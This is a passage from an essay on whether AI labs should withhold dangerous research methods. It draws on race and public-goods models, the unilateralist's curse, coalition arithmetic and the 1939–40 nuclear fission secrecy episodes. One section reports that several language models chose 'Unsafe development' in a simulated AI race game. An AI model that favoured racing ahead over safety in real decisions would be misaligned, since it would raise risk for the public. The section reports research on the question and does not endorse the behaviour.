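The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how much the risk of disaster reduces the value of racing. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Between these levels, both racing and keeping a safe pace are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

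In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the two levels are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Relative to their initial profits, two equally capable firms would each get 0.40 by keeping a safe pace together and about 0.345 by racing. If a firm with a small lead slowed until its rival caught up, and the rival kept racing, the firm would get 0.340. The loss from slowing alone is very small, but it is enough to make racing the better choice.

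A safe pace is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, the danger is greater, and firms are more patient. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm whose progress stays hidden can build a larger lead before its rival responds. When the hazard lies between the two levels, a safe pace may therefore last only if rivals can see each other's new capabilities soon enough.

This seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information increases the danger. But the teams in their model choose how careful to be only once, so information about a rival can affect only that choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to detect when a rival speeds up and respond by speeding up themselves, which discourages the rival from trying. Labs that withhold research to prevent misuse could avoid some of the drawbacks of secrecy by disclosing what their systems can do but not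 how they built them.

The model assumes that disaster ruins both firms, which fits misuse less well. Attackers who use a published method mostly harm other people, so the danger to the labs may be too small to make them hold back. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to keep a safe pace if they also took society's losses into account. In their model, a leader that slows down alone reduces the danger while its rival is still behind. Similarly, a lab that is the only one with a method can prevent its misuse until somebody else finds it.

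### People in an idealised AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round.

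The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe might lose everything. This risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

The maximum risk determines which game the players are in. Suppose each had to choose at the start between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, a player could expect these earnings:

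| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the other player does. At 60 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, and Safe is better for a player who is at least 68 per cent sure that the other will play Safe. At 90 per cent, a player needs to be only 3 per cent sure. Yet people chose Unsafe as often at 90 per cent as at 60. The game they played was more complicated, because they could change their minds and copy each other, but the researchers had also predicted more Safe play at 90 per cent. The players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played either.

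The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one analysis, this more than doubled the odds.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

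Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal. The experiment also leaves out the harm a company's choices do to others. Only the player who took the risk could suffer the setback, so the results cannot show whether people would hold back to protect outsiders.

Its finding about how players responded to an opponent's last move is the most relevant to publishing. A lab might also publish because a rival just did, and its reasons would be stronger than the players'. A player who kept choosing Safe after an opponent chose Unsafe still avoided the personal risk, but a lab that withholds a method its rival has already published protects nobody. The finding about falling behind is harder to apply, because choosing Unsafe moved a player forward directly, while publishing helps a lab catch up only if it gains more from outsiders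 than its rivals learn from what it publishes.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 54 per cent of the time. The share was 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for its Claude Opus 5.

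People and models with similar averages still played differently. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven, while individual models tended to keep to a few. The choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5 depended mainly on what their opponent had just done, while GPT-5-nano's depended more on the gap between the players.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. It chose Unsafe in 52 per cent of rounds with the ordinary instructions, and in 61 per cent when the researchers also explained the immediate consequences of each choice. A model that loses track of the race may choose Unsafe by mistake rather than to compete, so results like these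 are poor evidence of how a lab would respond when a rival publishes.

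## Many labs: one publisher is enough

When ten labs hold the same dangerous method, attackers need only one of them to publish it. If each lab independently withholds it with probability 0.95, the probability that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If each withholds it with probability 0.90, that probability falls to about 0.35.

The lab least likely to withhold a method has the most effect on whether it stays secret. If nine labs withhold with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.5, the method stays secret with probability 0.46. Raising the nine labs' probability to 1 increases that only to 0.50, while raising the tenth's to 0.9 increases it to 0.82.

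Labs don't always decide independently. A new law or a shared scare could push them all the same way. If ten labs each had a 0.95 probability of withholding a method and always decided alike, it would stay secret with probability 0.95. But counting labs understates the number of possible publishers, because employees can talk. If 50 people in each of ten labs know the method, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing it, it stays secret with probability 0.61.

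### Weakest-link and best-shot goods

A public good is a benefit that everyone can enjoy once it exists. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer used the term "weakest-link goods" for public goods whose level depends on the smallest contribution anyone makes. *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* (Brooks) recounts Hirshleifer's main example, a low-lying island called Anarchia where each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 article, gives the formula X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what everyone gets.

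A result that several labs already hold stays secret only until the first of them publishes it. If three labs are willing to wait 12, 9 and 3 months before publishing, the secret lasts three months.

With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, so X = max xᵢ. A software fix that one lab writes and gives away is an example, because nobody needs a second, worse one. Disclosure also has this form, since the lab most willing to publish determines whether the research becomes public.

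Weakest-link goods have an advantage over other public goods because nobody can enjoy them while leaving the work to others. An islander who builds no dyke gets flooded. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with people who contributed in turn. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

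However, an islander without a dyke gains only the money saved, while a lab that publishes alone also gains credit. If the credit is large enough, the labs are back in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, which gets harder as more labs join. In the two-lab stag hunt described earlier, a lab had to be two-thirds sure that its rival would withhold. With ten labs and the same payoffs, it has to be two-thirds sure that all nine others will, which means being about 96 per cent sure of each.

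Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, finds that a larger group need not make a system of this kind less reliable. When everyone has the same costs and benefits, the best outcome for each member is also the best for the group, whatever its size, but when costs differ, reliability falls as the group grows because each newcomer may be the one with the highest cost of taking care. AI labs do differ, since a lab that is behind can gain more from publishing than the leader can.

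Varian also considers legal liability. If one lab had to compensate the others whenever a secret got out, the others would lose nothing from a leak and would have no reason to be careful, even though keeping the secret depends on all of them. A negligence rule avoids this by setting a standard of care and holding liable only those who fall short of it. For publication, the standard could be a minimum period of silence. Labs would then also know which of the many possible periods to expect of each other.

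Brooks objects that Hirshleifer's islanders depend on each other less than they seem to. If two people share a square island, either can build a dyke around their own half. That takes three lengths of dyke instead of two, but it works even if the neighbour builds nothing. Software companies can likewise pay for defences that hold up after attackers learn the method, such as rewriting their most exposed programs. Secrecy is then less valuable, and one careless lab does less damage. Where no such defence exists, as with synthetic speech that imitates a familiar voice, everyone's safety does depend on the least careful lab.

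### The unilateralist's curse

In the cases so far, labs publish because they gain from it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that too much gets published even if every lab cares only about the common good. This happens whenever the labs judge the harm separately and sometimes get it wrong.

In their model, publication has a true value V to society, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N labs estimates V with a random error and publishes if its estimate is positive. The chance that at least one lab publishes a harmful result is

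1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where F(x) is the probability that a lab's error is no greater than x. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single lab would then publish by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With four labs, the chance that one of them does is about half, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

The labs in this model have no bias towards publishing, and their average estimate may be close to the truth. But the lab that most underestimates the harm makes the decision for everyone. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated what the goods were worth.

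*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the argument to companies developing advanced AI, and points out that it would hold even if the companies were purely altruistic. Self-interest makes the problem worse. With five labs, the chance that someone publishes the harmful result is 58 per cent, rising to 84 per cent if each lab also counts a private benefit of 0.5 in favour of publishing.

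The publisher may even be someone outside the group that first held the secret. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept quiet. Staff at a magazine, the *Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it. They argued that weakening nuclear secrecy justified the help it might give to countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa. Bostrom and his co-authors leave open whether the staff were wrong.

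### Remedies for well-meaning labs

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a party in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

- The labs can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may be impossible if explaining the method to nine other labs is the very disclosure they are worried about, and they may still disagree afterwards.
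- Each lab can correct its own estimate. If it turned out to be the only one in favour of publishing, that would be evidence that it had missed something. In one example, where results are as likely to be good as bad, a lab should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two labs, and above 1 when there are four.
- The labs can keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, such as a regulator, one lab chosen in advance or a majority vote.

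In 1974, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

The next table applies different decision rules to five labs with the same errors as before.

| Who decides | Chance of publishing a harmful result (V = −1) | Chance of publishing a beneficial result (V = +1) |
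|---|---|---|
| Any lab can publish | 58% | almost 100% |
| One lab chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Every lab has a veto | almost 0% | 42% |

A vote works well here because the errors are independent and mostly cancel out. It would work less well if all five labs had read the same mistaken paper. Deciding who votes is also difficult. Labs that dropped a line of research because it looked dangerous no longer have anything to publish, so a vote among labs with something to publish would lean towards publishing. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a party should have a vote if it intends to go ahead whatever the result.

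Obeying national law can shift the problem from labs to governments. If every lab follows its own government, the government most in favor of publication will allow it, and the result will be available everywhere.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the problem comes partly from naivety. A lab's choice matters only if nobody else publishes, so a rational lab should decide as if the others had all held back. But if every lab reasoned this way and stayed silent, their silence would no longer be evidence about the result, and each would have reason to trust its own judgement again. The post proposes that labs with a favourable view of a result publish it only some of the time. In its example of 15 labs, each right 75 per cent of the time, a lab with a favourable view publishes with a probability of about 15 per cent.

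By the post's formulas, some lab then publishes a harmful result 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if every lab follows its own view. A beneficial result stays unpublished 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, whether the result is harmful or beneficial, so careful thinking by each lab alone is a poor replacement for labs talking to each other.

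### When caution is the mistake

If every lab has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides for all, and in the table above more than half of the beneficial results go unpublished. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same problem in reverse. It could happen if several labs made a discovery together and agreed to publish only with everyone's consent.

They also admit that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They add that where other pressures already discourage acting alone, the curse may bring a group closer to the right amount of unilateral action.

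*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online post, holds that such pressures are still strong. Dissenters risk losing friendships, funding and promotions, and sometimes face lawsuits or prison, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress even more. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, but argues that people in those areas already understand the dangers and that altruists acting alone are a minor factor.

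Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, writes that institutions often deal with the curse already. For example, a chemist who forwards a doubtful drug candidate does little harm, because later trials exist to catch the side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, for poorly regulated ones, and for small chances of very large harm. He said future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, met all three conditions.

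Nobody can recall a published AI method if the decision to publish was wrong, so publishing has no equivalent of the later drug trials. This is a reason to defer to others when a result could do severe harm, but not to give them a veto over ordinary papers, where publishing by mistake would probably do little harm and withholding may do more. Google's internal review shows that there is also pressure against publishing.

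### How much delay a partial coalition adds

A group that can't persuade every lab to withhold may still delay publication. Suppose none of n labs has the method yet, and each finds it at a constant rate of λ a year, so that a single lab would take 1/λ years on average. If k of them have agreed to withhold, the other n − k will publish as soon as they find it. Their rates add up, because each gives the method another chance to appear, so the average wait for the first publication is

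1 / ((n − k)λ) years.

For ten labs that each find the method at a rate of 0.5 a year, this gives:

| Labs that withhold | Average wait | Chance that nobody publishes within six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 months | 8% |
| Five | 4.8 months | 29% |
| Nine | 24 months | 78% |

If half the labs withhold, the average wait therefore grows by only 2.4 months, because the last few labs to join make most of the difference. The first lab to adopt a policy of withholding adds about eight days, and the ninth adds a year. While a coalition is still growing, its early members give up credit in exchange for very little delay, which is a separate problem from whether they will stay.

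Withholding delays publication longer when a lab already has the method and no other lab does. If the lab withholds the method instead of publishing it immediately, the other nine labs take 2.7 months on average to find and publish it.

If nine labs instead withhold a method to keep the tenth behind, they can expect a lead of 24 months, the time the tenth needs to find the method itself. The lead is the same whether or not the tenth then publishes. But if the tenth does not publish, withholding to prevent misuse keeps working after the lead has ended.

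### Which labs withhold matters more than how many

Labs make discoveries at different rates. Suppose three leaders each find the method at a rate of 1 a year, and seven followers each find it at a rate of 0.2 a year. The average wait for publication, in months, is 12 divided by the combined yearly rate of the labs that would publish.

| Who withholds | Combined rate of the others | Average wait |
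|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.4 a year | 2.7 months |
| The seven followers | 3 a year | 4 months |
| Two of the leaders | 2.4 a year | 5 months |
| All three leaders | 1.4 a year | 8.6 months |
| All three leaders and five followers | 0.4 a year | 30 months |

Withholding by two leaders delays publication more than withholding by all seven followers. If nine labs withhold, the wait for publication is one year when the remaining lab is a leader and five years when it is a follower.

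A coalition of leaders may also be easier to form, since leaders tend to lose by publishing. But for the same reason, its members may be promising only what they would have done anyway. If all three leaders would have kept the method secret for commercial reasons, the wait would be 8.6 months even without their agreement. Only persuading followers to join would then lengthen the wait, and adding five of them would bring it to 30 months.

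Outsiders who have no wish to publish also matter. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the effect of publishing depends on whether AI expertise and computing power are concentrated among mainstream researchers or are also available to attackers. They expect states to be the hardest to hold back, because some may employ researchers who could make the discovery themselves. A coalition of well-known labs can therefore keep a method from criminals for longer than from a foreign intelligence service.

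### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that labs make discoveries independently. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked for cases where researchers found the same thing at the same time, using papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Filtering reduced almost 484,000 pairs of papers to 162 candidates, and only four of those were on the same topic. Simultaneous discoveries appeared to be about ten times rarer in AI than in physics.

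Apparent simultaneous discoveries can also come from a single team. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 highly cited papers that its method had flagged as possible cases. It confirmed 64, of which 34 were independent and 30 were cases where the same authors had spread their findings over several publications.

If independent discovery is rare, the rates in these examples are too high. Halving every rate would double every wait, but if half the labs then withheld, the wait would still only double again. The studies could also underestimate how common independent discovery is, because a lab that sees its result in someone else's paper may never publish its own. Attackers can also use a different method that does the same job.

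Labs can also make a discovery at about the same time because they were all waiting for the same thing, such as a better chip. Suppose the chip is a year away on average and, once it arrives, each of the ten labs finds the method at a rate of 6 a year. The average wait until a lab publishes the method is 12.2 months if nobody withholds, 12.4 months if five labs do, and 14 months even if nine do.

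Constant rates are another simplification, and they make estimates of long delays the least reliable. A lab usually gets closer to a result as it works, and better tools can speed up every lab at once. If the rates in the first example doubled after a year, the wait with nine labs withholding would fall from 24 months to about 17. With none withholding, it would stay at 2.4 months, because a lab would almost certainly have published before the rates changed.

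Withholding may also slow the labs outside the coalition, if they build on its published papers. Suppose five of the ten labs withhold, and the rate at each of the other five drops from 0.5 a year to 0.3 because they have less to read. The wait is then 8 months instead of 4.8. How much a given group of labs relies on others' papers is an empirical question. Withholding one finished method slows outsiders less than withholding the work that leads up to it.

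If the outsiders respond by investing more, the wait gets shorter. At a rate of 0.8 each, the five would publish after 3 months on average, and at a rate of 1 the coalition would cause no delay. In general, a coalition's effect disappears if the outsiders' rate rises by a factor of n / (n − k). Their rate would have to double if half the labs withhold, and increase tenfold if nine out of ten do. In the example with three leaders, the seven followers would have to become more than three times as fast to offset the leaders' withholding.

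*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if one lab slows its research, the others could either slow down or speed up. In the model, N labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. When the labs start out equal, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning it. Otherwise they speed up. The threshold is 3 for three labs but 80 for ten, so with many labs the others would probably speed up.

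A lab that withholds its papers may still be researching at full speed, so its rivals have less opportunity to get ahead than they do in Gan's model. But they may still spend more if they suspect it is hiding a lead. Gan also finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. That result concerns losing control of AI and leaves out misuse and foreign rivals. Even so, it gives a coalition a reason to explain what kind of finding it is withholding and why, so that outsiders don't mistake a precaution for an attempt to win.

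## The nuclear fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists twice tried to stop rival laboratories from publishing research on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. The first attempt, in early 1939, failed when a group in Paris decided to publish. The second, in 1940, kept several important results out of print. Both times, the physicists wanted to keep the results from Nazi Germany while sharing them among friendly laboratories, so the case is mainly evidence about withholding research from a rival. They were not worried about criminals, because only a state could afford to build an atomic bomb.

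A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons. If these cause more than one further split on average, the splits multiply in a chain reaction. Whether a bomb was possible therefore depended partly on how many neutrons each split released.

### Szilard's request

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science.

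News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission. He warned of bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments", but did not yet ask Joliot to do anything. Physicists in America were discussing whether to stop publishing, he wrote, and he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski concluded that Szilard had probably given up the idea, and in March they reported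 in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had meanwhile found the same thing in separate experiments at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. He disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay printing.

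When the French note appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He also expected Joliot to feel pressure to stop publishing if the Americans withheld their results while still reading his. This would have worked only if Joliot valued seeing the American results more than getting credit for his own.

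### Why the Paris group published

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who knew Halban well, cabled him a full proposal. Laboratories would send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime.

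Most of the replies were favourable:

- In America, a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review* joined the plan. At Columbia, the senior physicist George Pegram was still deciding.
- In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promptly gave their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.
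- Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, was visiting America. He doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that secrecy would work, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned of a February report by Science Service, an American news agency, that the Washington group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. Szilard cabled back that these neutrons were a harmless side effect, since they appeared some time after fission, and that the Washington group had agreed to cooperate. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish. On 7 April his group sent *Nature* its estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Pegram then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia physicists published as well.

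Joliot gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that other laboratories were working on the question and that the scientific and popular press had already explained how much energy a chain reaction could release. He agreed with the principle of a pact, but thought it had to cover every laboratory capable of doing the work. Taken literally, that would have included laboratories in Germany, the country from which the pact was meant to withhold the research.

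The French physicists later recalled other reasons, which Weart collected. They feared that competitors would eclipse them and leave them struggling to raise money to develop nuclear power. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement when the proposal, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Even if everyone did, they expected private copies of papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

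The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), says instead that Joliot refused "apparently" because the *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined. Joliot's own cables and letter, which are better evidence of his thinking, don't mention this.

Doubt about whether others would keep silent is the problem in a stag hunt, and reassurance could have eased it. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. But reassurance would not have removed their belief that the findings would leak, or their need to show results to their funders. The proposal protected their claim to a discovery but gave them nothing to show in public. As in the weakest-link model, one group's refusal was enough to end the silence.

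The French estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

The French figure may have caused alarm partly because it was wrong. The historian Alex Wellerstein says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that it was too high by about one neutron per fission, the accepted value being 2.5. The Columbia physicists had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, so their papers alone might have alarmed fewer people. Still, withholding both teams' papers would not have hidden the basic danger. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study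 of reactions to the discovery during 1939, calls it "common knowledge" that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer.

### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but their colleagues in the United States and the Soviet Union largely kept publishing. In February 1940, Szilard withheld his paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

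Szilard saw that withholding papers hurt young physicists more than established ones. He suggested to the government's uranium committee that the young physicists receive some compensation, such as a salary supplement from a special fund. The committee did little, and at its meeting in late April an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised this through the National Research Council, a body of scientists that advised the government. Smyth dates his proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the beginning of June. The Council set up a Reference Committee for research in every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. The procedure was simple:

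1. A journal editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent it to Breit, or to the main committee's chairman, who passed it on.
2. Breit usually circulated it to the subcommittee, whose members judged whether publication was safe.
3. Breit told the editor the result. Some papers went ahead as harmless, while the sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers.

Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Participation was voluntary. Smyth calls the arrangement very successful but adds that war work soon absorbed most physicists, leaving hardly any papers to review.

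One important result appeared in print while Breit was still organising. In late May, Louis Turner at Princeton had sent Szilard a paper predicting that neutrons in a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay it, partly by implying that an official effort to withhold papers was already under way. On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, without seeing the connection with fission research.

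Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Weart thinks the protests helped settle the argument for secrecy. McMillan and Abelson had broken no promise. Researchers can't withhold a dangerous result if they don't know it is dangerous, and an outside reviewer who knew of Turner's paper could have warned them.

Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter and sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed unpublished until after the war, according to a review in *Inference* (2021) of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*. The table combines these results with others that Weart lists.

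| Finding | Date | Published at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons can split uranium | December 1938 | Yes |
| Fission releases two or more neutrons | Spring 1939 | Yes |
| Uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, is the one that splits | 1939 | Yes |
| Carbon can slow neutrons in a reactor | Spring 1940 | No |
| A reactor could produce plutonium | Spring 1940 | No |
| Enough uranium-235 for a bomb can be separated | Spring 1940 | No |
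| Neutrons turn uranium into neptunium | June 1940 | Yes |
| Plutonium exists | December 1940 | No |

The findings that physicists left unpublished were mostly about how to make a bomb, which the published findings had made conceivable. Szilard had hoped for something like this in July 1939, when he wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up and physicists might still set up "a sort of second line of defense".

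### Graphite and the German programme

Of the results kept secret, the carbon measurement is the most likely to have made a difference. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split uranium more easily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. In spring 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbs few enough for graphite, a form of carbon, to be used. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the figure, but Pegram eventually asked Fermi to keep it secret.

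German physicists concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might "conceivably" have changed the course of the war. But withholding it also left allied scientists uninformed, and the French physicists who escaped to England had settled on heavy water as well. The British followed them.

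Later research suggests that secrecy mattered less than previously thought. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024), by a team led by Patrick Park at Princeton, argues that the Germans made a rational choice given their materials and wartime priorities. The graphite that Walther Bothe tested in Germany contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons, than any Fermi considered. The Americans could make purer graphite because they had exceptionally pure petroleum coke. According to EPJ's summary of the research, tests in January 1941 left Fermi as discouraged about graphite as Bothe was.

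An earlier reanalysis had concluded that a reactor could have run on Bothe's graphite. If so, the American figure might have led the Germans to reconsider graphite, and withholding it may have mattered a great deal. If Park's team is right, the figure could at most have persuaded them that purer graphite was worth the expense. Nobody has shown that secrecy delayed the German programme, though it may have.

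### What Flerov noticed

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build one. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* reports that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

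Flerov was unusually well placed to notice because he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and had announced it in the *Physical Review* in 1940, as JF Ptak Science Books describes.

Flerov could infer from the missing papers that a programme probably existed, but not that graphite worked as a moderator or that a reactor could make plutonium. Soviet interest also predated his inference. In February 1941, V. A. Maslov had written to the defence commissar calling for military use of atomic energy and citing research papers, "most of them published abroad". Soviet intelligence was also at work, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's inference changed.

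### What AI research shares with fission research

At first, very few laboratories could do the crucial work. Weart finds that in early 1939 only the Columbia physicists were attempting an experiment like the French one. In AI, few companies can afford the largest training runs, but many more research groups can discover a method that needs less computing power. A pact to withhold research would therefore often need more members.

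Physicists also depended on a few journals. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, where Breit could stop them. AI researchers can post papers, code and weights online without going through an editor. Most leading AI researchers, however, work for companies that can review their papers before release, as Google does. A committee like Breit's could work with those company reviewers, but it would miss independent researchers and any company that declined to take part.

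The war made physicists more willing to withhold research. As German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". Competing AI companies have no such common enemy, although a serious attack using AI could give them a shared reason to withhold research.

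The physicists expected secrecy to be temporary and under their own control. Wellerstein explains that their review system instead grew into government secrecy and then military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. An AI lab invited to join a voluntary scheme might reasonably fear that it would develop the same way.

Breit's promise to publish later with the original date would be easy to copy in AI. It would protect a researcher's claim to a discovery, but a company might still lose customers by waiting. The French worry about money for nuclear power suggests that credit alone would not always be enough to persuade people to wait.

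A country that knew the physics still needed uranium, a suitable moderator and a huge industrial effort to build a bomb. The American programme cost about 2 billion dollars. A state that wants to train the most powerful AI models faces a similar barrier in the cost of chips and electricity. But a criminal who reads a method for finding software flaws may need only an existing model and a modest budget, so publishing the method would leave defenders much less time to prepare.

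## The argument that rivalry with China makes restraint futile

In 1939 Joliot thought that a pact on fission research had to cover every laboratory capable of doing the work. Opponents of restraint in American AI make a similar point about China. Wang and Bequelin, in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos*, write that almost every serious proposal in Washington to limit AI companies meets the objection that it would hand China an advantage. Applied to publishing research, the argument has four steps:

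1. Chinese labs will soon reach any result that an American lab withholds, whatever the American lab does.
2. They will publish the result or use it.
3. Either way, the harm that the American lab hoped to prevent will happen.
4. In the meantime, the American lab gives up credit, recruits and outside help, and defenders go without the result.

If all four are true, withholding has a downside and prevents nothing. The argument applies even if only one Chinese lab publishes and the rest are careful.

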